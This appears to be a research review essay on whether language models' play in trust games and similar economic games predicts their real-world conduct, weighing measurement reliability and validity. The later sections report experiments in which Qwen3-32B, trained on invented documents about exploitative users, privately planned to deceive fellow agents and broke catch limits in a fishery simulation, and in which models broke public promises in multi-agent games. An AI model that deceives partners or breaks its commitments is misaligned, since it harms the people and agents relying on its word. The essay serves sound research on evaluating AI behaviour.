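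Yet GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all its dictator games and was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs of the ultimatum game. This kind of test favours a model that always gives a common human answer. Suppose 40 per cent of people give $50 and the rest choose many different amounts. A model that always gives $50 will never lose a comparison, although it doesn't match the choices of the other 60 per cent.

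Wang and colleagues also measured the spread of decisions as a fraction of the possible range. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama and 0.054 for GPT-4o. Llama's spread was the closest to people's, but the model failed the comparison test in two games. Either model could therefore count as the better imitation of people, depending on the measure.

### When a change in behaviour is reasonable

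A defender of these tests can reply that people are sensitive to the setup too. Senders in Ashraf et al.'s study sent less if they had played the dictator games first. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which people, too, became less generous as social distance increased. An agent that played the same way in every situation would be reliable in a sense, but not very intelligent.

This is a fair reply when the change gives the player a reason to act differently. A selfish player has such a reason when the last round is known, but not when the options are presented as a list. However, researchers can usually think of a possible reason after seeing the results, so having one is not enough. If the model is responding to that reason, the effect should also appear when researchers describe the same situation in other words.

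In Long and Teplica's experiment, if a partner is certain to make the same choice as you, contributing all 10 points earns each player 16, while keeping them earns each player 10. Even a selfish player therefore has good reason to contribute more in a game with its copy, and all four models did so in the first version. The same reasoning applied in the second version, but the increase mostly disappeared, so the models were probably responding to something else in the first prompt.

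More runs of the same prompt cannot reveal this kind of problem. Suppose a researcher tries W wordings of a prompt and runs each one n times. If results typically vary by σ_w between wordings and by σ_r between runs, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(Wn)).

Suppose the amount an agent sends has a standard deviation of $1 between wordings and $1 between runs of the same wording. With 100 runs of one wording, the standard error of the average is about $1.00, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Splitting the 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to about $0.33. Now suppose the agent sends $1.50 more on average to one kind of partner than to another, and the researcher worded the prompts for each partner independently. That difference is about equal to its standard error with one wording per partner, and more than three times its standard error with ten.

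### What a reliable report includes

Researchers do not yet follow a common standard. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments and found that only four reported how many answers were unusable. They recommend using the default temperature with a fixed random seed, avoiding personas unless the study needs them, and stating the payment rule as a human experiment would. They also recommend giving examples and checking comprehension for complex tasks, asking separate questions in separate messages, letting the model answer freely, and reporting the share of invalid answers.

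These are sensible defaults, and they would make studies easier to compare. But if every team used the same format, their results could agree because of the format, so some variation has to be part of the design. For a trust game, a reader needs at least:

- the full prompt, including the history shown and what it says about the partner, the goal and the end of the game
- the exact model version, the date, the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
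- the results for each wording, with the number of runs
- the spread of choices as well as the average, separately for each game and type of partner
- the number of unusable answers and how the program treated them
- the results of a comprehension check and of at least one disguised or altered version of the game

Researchers should also publish the raw decisions. Affonso has published them for every trial, so anyone can calculate how often GPT-5 Mini cooperated in the four prisoner's dilemmas alone.

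## Whether play in the game predicts conduct outside it

If an agent sends $6 under every wording a researcher tries, the result is reliable, but it does not show whether the agent will deal honestly with a customer's supplier. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind raise the question of what a language model's behaviour in a game is evidence of.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users claim it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes three types of evidence for it. Applied to the trust game, they would be:

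- Content: the test covers the whole property and not just an easily measured part. The trust game covers returning money that one could keep, but not lying, keeping a secret or finishing a job properly.
- Criterion: the score agrees with something outside the test, such as how an agent handles a supplier's overpayment.
- Convergent and discriminant: the score agrees with other tests of trustworthiness, and does not simply follow tests of something else, such as obedience or arithmetic.

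Customers need evidence that the score predicts conduct, and this is the type that researchers have collected least.

### The argument from play to disposition

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Researchers who call a model trusting or an unconditional defector are attributing a disposition to it, and the inference from its play needs something like four premises:

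1. The agent treats the payoffs as mattering.
2. The choice is the agent's own policy, not an imitation of a person or a textbook player.
3. The choice is stable when irrelevant details change.
4. The same tendency carries over to real tasks.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model could have a stable policy of its own but apply it only in situations that look like games.

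### Imaginary money and other people's money

In the original experiment, people took home the cash they had kept. A language model gets no money, so it gives up nothing by returning $9. Its generosity in the game is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave when being generous required a sacrifice.

Models respond somewhat to the size of imaginary sums. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* used budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Before any attempt to build trust, GPT-4o invested an average of 79 per cent of the smallest budget and 71 per cent of the largest. Gemini 2.0's share fell from 58 to 33 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 invested 75 per cent of both the smallest and the largest. The samples are small because the 36 prompts were split across the three budgets. People also become less generous when more is at stake, and a model could reproduce that pattern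 from its training text without treating the money as important.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested more directly whether a model pursues the payoff it is given. In a simulated hotel market, a small open model played a seller under three instructions. The seller earned 25.8 on average when told to be compliant, 57.5 when told to be self-interested, and only 33.8 when told to press harder for profit. Under this last instruction, it asked more questions that could help it extract money from the buyer (0.83 per conversation, up from 0.17), so it may have been trying to profit but doing it poorly. There were only 18 conversations, and Zhu and Chang treat the result as inconclusive.

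The best reply to the objection is that the test doesn't require payoffs to matter to a model as wages matter to a person. A purchasing agent doesn't own the money it spends, either. The agent only has to respond to payoffs in the game much as it would to the money in its customer's account, and researchers can check part of this by changing the payoffs. When the game was likely to end, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating and GPT-4o mini cooperated even more, so Gemini does better on such a check.

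Whether play in the game predicts conduct outside it may depend on whether the agent treats the money as its own. The usual prompt gives the model $10 of its own, whereas a working agent spends its owner's money. Llama 4 Scout evidently treats these situations differently, since it was far more generous as a player than as an adviser.

People also apply different standards to machines that act for someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, questioned 2,658 people in representative samples from Britain and the United States. In the first of two experiments, participants rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person had chosen the division, and others read that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Participants could earn an extra 50p by giving the most common rating, which encouraged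 them to report the social norm instead of their own opinion.

Participants judged a machine's offers less appropriate than a person's, although the most common response did not change. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a person's. They did not object more to a rejection by a machine than to one by a person.

The ratings covered dictator and ultimatum games, and nobody asked the participants how they would want their own agent to play a trust game. Still, the results suggest that acting for its owner does not excuse an agent's stingy offer. A test of delegated conduct should therefore state who owns the money and what the owner has authorised.

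### Imitation and stability

A model that recognises the game may be repeating what it has read about it, or it may be obeying an instruction. Under the scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a sound study of AI behaviour should address pattern matching, memorisation and compliance with instructions as alternative explanations.

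There is some evidence that models do more than follow the prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a public goods game under instructions to adopt different personalities. GPT-4o followed the instructions perfectly, but Claude stayed fairly cooperative even when the prompt was selfish, so its cooperation must have come partly from the model. However, GPT-4o's choices varied greatly with the language of the prompt, and the models' preferred strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma shifted with language too. The payoffs are the same in every language, so it is hard to describe such choices as following a single policy.

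Another reply is that imitation may not matter. Developers train models to play a helpful assistant, and if a model plays that character both in the game and at work, its behaviour in the game is a good guide to its behaviour at work. A customer doesn't need to know whether there is a different "real" model underneath. This reply fails if the model imitates different characters in the two settings, such as an economics student in the game and an assistant at work.

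Changes in wording, role and format often alter a model's choices, which is evidence against the premise that its behaviour is stable. However, its average over many choices may still be stable. People are inconsistent too, so psychologists ask many questions and add up the answers. Experiments are needed to show whether the total predicts anything outside the test, and researchers have studied this for much longer in people than in machines.

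### How well games predict what people do

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates and had 196 of them play a trust game three to four weeks later. The students met their partners before they played. A sender could pass on up to $15, which the experimenters doubled instead of tripling.

The survey included standard questions such as whether most people can be trusted. An index of the answers correlated at 0.34 with how much the same person returned as a receiver, but none of ten versions of the broad questions correlated significantly with how much a person sent. People who said they trusted others were therefore more trustworthy in the game, but not detectably more trusting. Ashraf et al. later found the same pattern.

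The students' past behaviour was a better guide to how much they sent. Glaeser and colleagues asked how often they lent money or belongings to friends and how often they left their hallway door unlocked. An index of these habits correlated at 0.22 with the amount sent. This is some evidence of a lasting tendency, but the index accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in amounts sent.

The students also took another test of trust. The experimenters told each student they would deliberately drop an envelope containing $10 and addressed to the student, and asked how much the student thought this was worth. Someone who trusts strangers to pass on a lost envelope should give a figure close to $10. The correlation between these valuations and the amounts sent in the trust game was only 0.16, although both were supposed to measure trust in others.

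The best evidence that the game can predict conduct outside it concerns receivers. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) had members of a Peruvian lending programme play a trust game. Those who were trustworthy in the game were less likely to default on their loans. Karlan found no similar support for the amount sent as a measure of trust. The prediction may have worked because repaying a loan is much like returning money in the game.

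Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, are more sceptical. They represent a person's satisfaction with an action as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the size of the stakes, n the social norm against the action and s the amount of scrutiny. People feel worse about acting selfishly when they are watched, so they will look kinder in a laboratory than they are elsewhere. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which 22 of 48 dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, compared with 12 of 77 when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. They acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result.

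List compared how sports-card dealers behaved in a laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at the show, where the dealers did not know that anyone was recording their behaviour. There, price and quality were almost unrelated unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The dealers' apparent gratitude in the laboratory was mostly a response to being watched, and their honesty at the show depended on whether their reputation was at stake.

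Levitt and List also point to differences in context, stakes and who chooses to take part. The last is less of a problem for AI, because a researcher can test the same model that a company will use. Scrutiny remains a problem if a model can detect that it is being tested.

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports a study of seven games, including two trust games, with 363 participants. As each participant left the laboratory on another day, an assistant asked them for a donation, the use of a phone, or help carrying boxes. Only one of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Decisions were more consistent from one game to another, with about two thirds of those correlations significant.

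This result is discouraging but not decisive, because each request reached only 44 to 73 people and carrying boxes is not much like returning an investment. With 50 people, a correlation below about 0.28 would not be statistically significant.

*Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, by Navarro-Martínez and Wang, offers the most hopeful evidence that play in games predicts conduct outside them. The researchers had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days. Play correlated weakly with single acts, but predicted conduct much better when the researchers combined many rounds and many acts.

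The improvement follows from the mathematics of measurement error. If R₁ is the share of variation in a game score that reflects stable differences between people, and R₂ is the same share for an act outside, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

Suppose the true correlation between play in the game and conduct outside it is 0.6, and the reliabilities of a single game and a single act are R₁ = 0.3 and R₂ = 0.2. The observed correlation between one game and one act would be only 0.15. Averaging n measurements raises a reliability R to nR/(1 + (n − 1)R), so seven rounds would raise R₁ to 0.75 and 14 acts would raise R₂ to 0.78. The observed correlation would then be 0.46. For a language model, the repeated measurements would have to use different wordings and situations.

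### What models say and how they play

A match between a model's answers about trust and its play would be evidence that both measure the same thing. A study by Mannekote and colleagues suggests that the match is poor. They scored how well each model's predicted ranking of groups of people matched the ranking in its play, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. When the models predicted amounts in dollars, the median score across nine traits was 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.83 for Gemma 2.

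All three models always predicted the order correctly for openness to experience and incorrectly for education. But in their dollar predictions, they badly misjudged how much even openness mattered. The share of variation they attributed to it differed from its actual share by more than 50 percentage points. Giving a model its own predictions before it played improved the match between predictions and play in some cases, but giving it predictions that the researchers had altered tended to worsen the match. A researcher therefore cannot rely on making a character more trusting by telling the model that it is.

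*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* compared investments with an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships. It also measured how often one model could persuade another to change its answer to a contentious question. The experiment included 24 ways of building trust, such as friendly conversation or telling a model that it had worked with its partner for a long time.

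Friendly conversation made GPT-4o express much more trust in its partner but barely changed how much it invested. Every approach made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. Across the 24 approaches, correlations between the three types of measure ranged from low to strongly negative, so some approaches that raised trust by one measure lowered it by another.

Flattery may explain part of this. The partner itself asked the questions, including whether the model felt secure because the partner would never let it down, and a polite model will say yes. GPT-4o also had little room to increase its investment, because it was already investing 79 per cent of the small budgets. The correlations compare ways of building trust, not models, so they do not show whether a model that scores higher than others on the questionnaire also invests more.

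### Training a model to distrust people

Kumar and colleagues changed what a model believes about people, then measured its behaviour in the trust game and several other settings. They started with 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher asking for a literature review. They used these to generate four sets of about 12,000 invented documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or just finishing the job. In the exploitative version, the researcher used the review to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence.

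The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set and repeated the training three times. The main comparison is between the copies trained on helpful users (the "trusting" copies) and those trained on exploitative users (the "distrustful" copies).

With no record of the other player's behaviour, the trusting copies expected more money back and sent more. Kumar and colleagues then showed each copy a record of ten earlier exchanges. In some versions a random device decided how much to return, and the record showed the same amounts. The average transfers out of $10 were:

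| Earlier exchanges | Who decides the return | Trusting copies | Distrustful copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good returns | Person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Good returns | Random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Poor returns | Person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Poor returns | Random device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The training made the distrustful copies send less to people but not to the device, so their distrust was specific to people rather than a general stinginess or fear of risk.

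The choices are still not very sensible. A sender who cares about money should send nothing after ten poor returns, whether a person or a device is responsible. Whatever the device did not return went to the other participant, so a copy that would not trust a person with a dollar was willing to give a person most of $21. The trusting copies were also odd, because they sent nothing after three poor returns but $4.30 after ten.

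Kumar and colleagues also placed the models in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and each tries to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, so the lake recovers fully if each agent takes 10 tons. Untrained agents took 10 tons each and lasted the full 12 months in all five runs.

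When a distrustful copy replaced one of the five, none of the 15 groups lasted 12 months, and the average was 3.7 months. The distrustful agent took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10 each. This left about 37 tons, which could grow back only to about 73. In every run, its private notes for the first month included a plan to mislead the others, and when it promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded that limit 82 per cent of the time. In one run it planned to take 12 tons after agreeing to 10, because it could pass off the difference as a mistake. When a trusting copy replaced one of the five instead, 14 of 15 groups survived.

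Training on descriptions of users changed behaviour in both the trust game and the fishery, in the expected direction. A small amount of such text was enough. When exploitative documents made up 1 per cent of the training text, the copies endorsed the claims about exploitative users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. Training on stories about misbehaving AI did not have the same effect, and 5 of 15 groups with one agent trained this way survived.

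### Where the scores and the conduct disagree

The results are less tidy when the untrained model is included. With no record to go on, both the trusting and the distrustful copies sent more than the original model, even though the distrustful copies had the lowest trust scores on a questionnaire. Ranking the three by their transfers gives the wrong order for the fishery:

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Rank by amount sent to a stranger | Groups of five copies that lasted 12 months |
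|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Distrustful | 2 | 0 of 15 |
| Original | 3 | 5 of 5 |

Choosing fishing partners by their transfers in the trust game would have put the original model last, even though it was the only one that reliably kept the lake's fish from dying out. The comparison is imperfect because all the fishery agents had some extra training to reduce formatting errors, and the remaining errors may have harmed the trained copies more.

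A low transfer in the trust game also did not predict caution in responding to ordinary requests for help. The distrustful copies inferred bad intentions from 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other versions. Yet they gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did (an average score of 0.27 against 0.03) and slightly less with harmless ones (0.79 against 0.87).

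Some findings also changed when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo. After poor returns, distrustful OLMo copies sent more to a device than to a person ($3.50 against $1.50), as the Qwen copies had. But trusting OLMo copies sent the device more than distrustful ones did ($6.50), the reverse of the Qwen result. However, OLMo's transfers to strangers fell in a sensible order, with the original model's $2.30 between those of the trusting and distrustful copies. A single distrustful agent had a similar effect on the OLMo fishery, although groups of untrained OLMo agents already failed about half the time.

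### Why a shared cause is not a prediction

Kumar and colleagues show that one kind of training can change both play in the game and conduct outside it. A model's play may still not predict its conduct, because models on the market differ in many ways besides the text about users they were trained on.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's transfer and its conduct in a shared task both equal its trust in people, x, plus separate influences that each have a variance of 1. The correlation between them is then

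Var(x) / (Var(x) + 1).

If researchers train half their models to x = 2 and half to x = −2, the variance of x is 4 and the correlation between play in the game and conduct outside it is 0.8. If x varies much less among ordinary models, with a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.2. The causal link is equally strong in both cases, but in the second case the game is nearly useless for choosing between models.

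The experiment is still valuable because it makes a common tendency behind play and conduct more plausible and gives researchers models with known differences on which to try their tests. But Kumar and colleagues also observed the differences in behaviour only in simulations, and they note that they did not test the models with real users.

### Conduct that changes from game to game

If a tendency does not carry over from one game to another, it is unlikely to carry over to a job. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their word in six games, none of them the trust game. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. Every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted.

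| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

These figures come from groups in which all five agents used the same model. No single percentage could describe the honesty of any of the three models, and honesty also varied by round. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent acted against its announcement in the first round. Only between 6 and 28 per cent did so in later rounds, so a test with only one round would have made Claude look completely dishonest.

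The restaurant game also shows that counting every broken announcement as deception doesn't separate those that harm the group from those that don't. Each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, since the others share the cost, but everyone is better off if all order cheaply. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often. GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive meal, which harmed the group, while Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off.

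In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. This looks like deliberate deception, but Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generates the written plan, which may not reflect what produced the choice.

These difficulties also arise in a more realistic setting. Zhu and Chang first found that two rules for their hotel market, one restricting questions about a buyer's finances and one preventing sellers from forcing extras on buyers, raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 for models of three sizes. But the agents under the rules also used a different offer form, which let buyers decline extras. When all agents used the same form, the effects were 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8. The first results partly reflected the difference in forms, so they would have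 been a misleading check on a game score.

They recommend four checks before drawing conclusions from such a market. The agents should respond to their stated incentives, only the rule under study should differ between conditions, the effect should be larger than the random variation between runs, and the results should report each party's gains as well as the total.

### The missing study

The most direct test would be to score many models in the trust game and see whether the scores predict what the same models do in realistic work. Researchers do not seem to have run this test, but human studies and the experiments above suggest how to design it.

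Each model would play both sender and receiver under many wordings, along with the control games that separate trust from generosity. The researchers would publish their predictions before starting the work tasks. Otherwise, with enough scores and tasks, a few correlations will look impressive by chance, as one did in the study by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez.

The tasks should resemble the roles in the game without mentioning it. In a task for the receiver's role, an agent that handles a company's accounts could discover that a supplier has refunded the same invoice twice. In a task for the sender's role, a purchasing agent could decide how large a deposit to pay an unfamiliar supplier before delivery, with an insured deposit as a comparison. Experts could help match tasks to games, as *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) does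 with field settings for human studies. Each role would need several tasks, because a single act is a poor measure of an agent's conduct.

The owner's instructions need particular care, because an agent that keeps a double refund might be dishonest or might think it has a duty to protect its owner's money. Some versions of the task should state that the company returns overpayments, and others should leave the decision to the agent.

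Before testing commercial models, the researchers could try the tasks on simple programs with known behaviour and on models trained with Kumar and colleagues' method. If the tasks cannot distinguish an agent built to cheat from one built to be honest, the researchers could learn nothing about the game from a low correlation between it and the tasks.

The study would also need about 29 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Affonso's comparison had 25. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, so 29 models from seven companies provide less information than 29 unrelated ones. The analysis should check whether adding the game results improves the predictions a customer could already make from the developer's name and the model's general ability.

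Even a real correlation might be of limited use to someone choosing between two agents. If scores and conduct are jointly normal with correlation r, the agent with the higher score also behaves better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Glaeser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between their students' attitudes and the money they returned. With a correlation of that size, a customer who picked the higher-scoring agent would choose correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.
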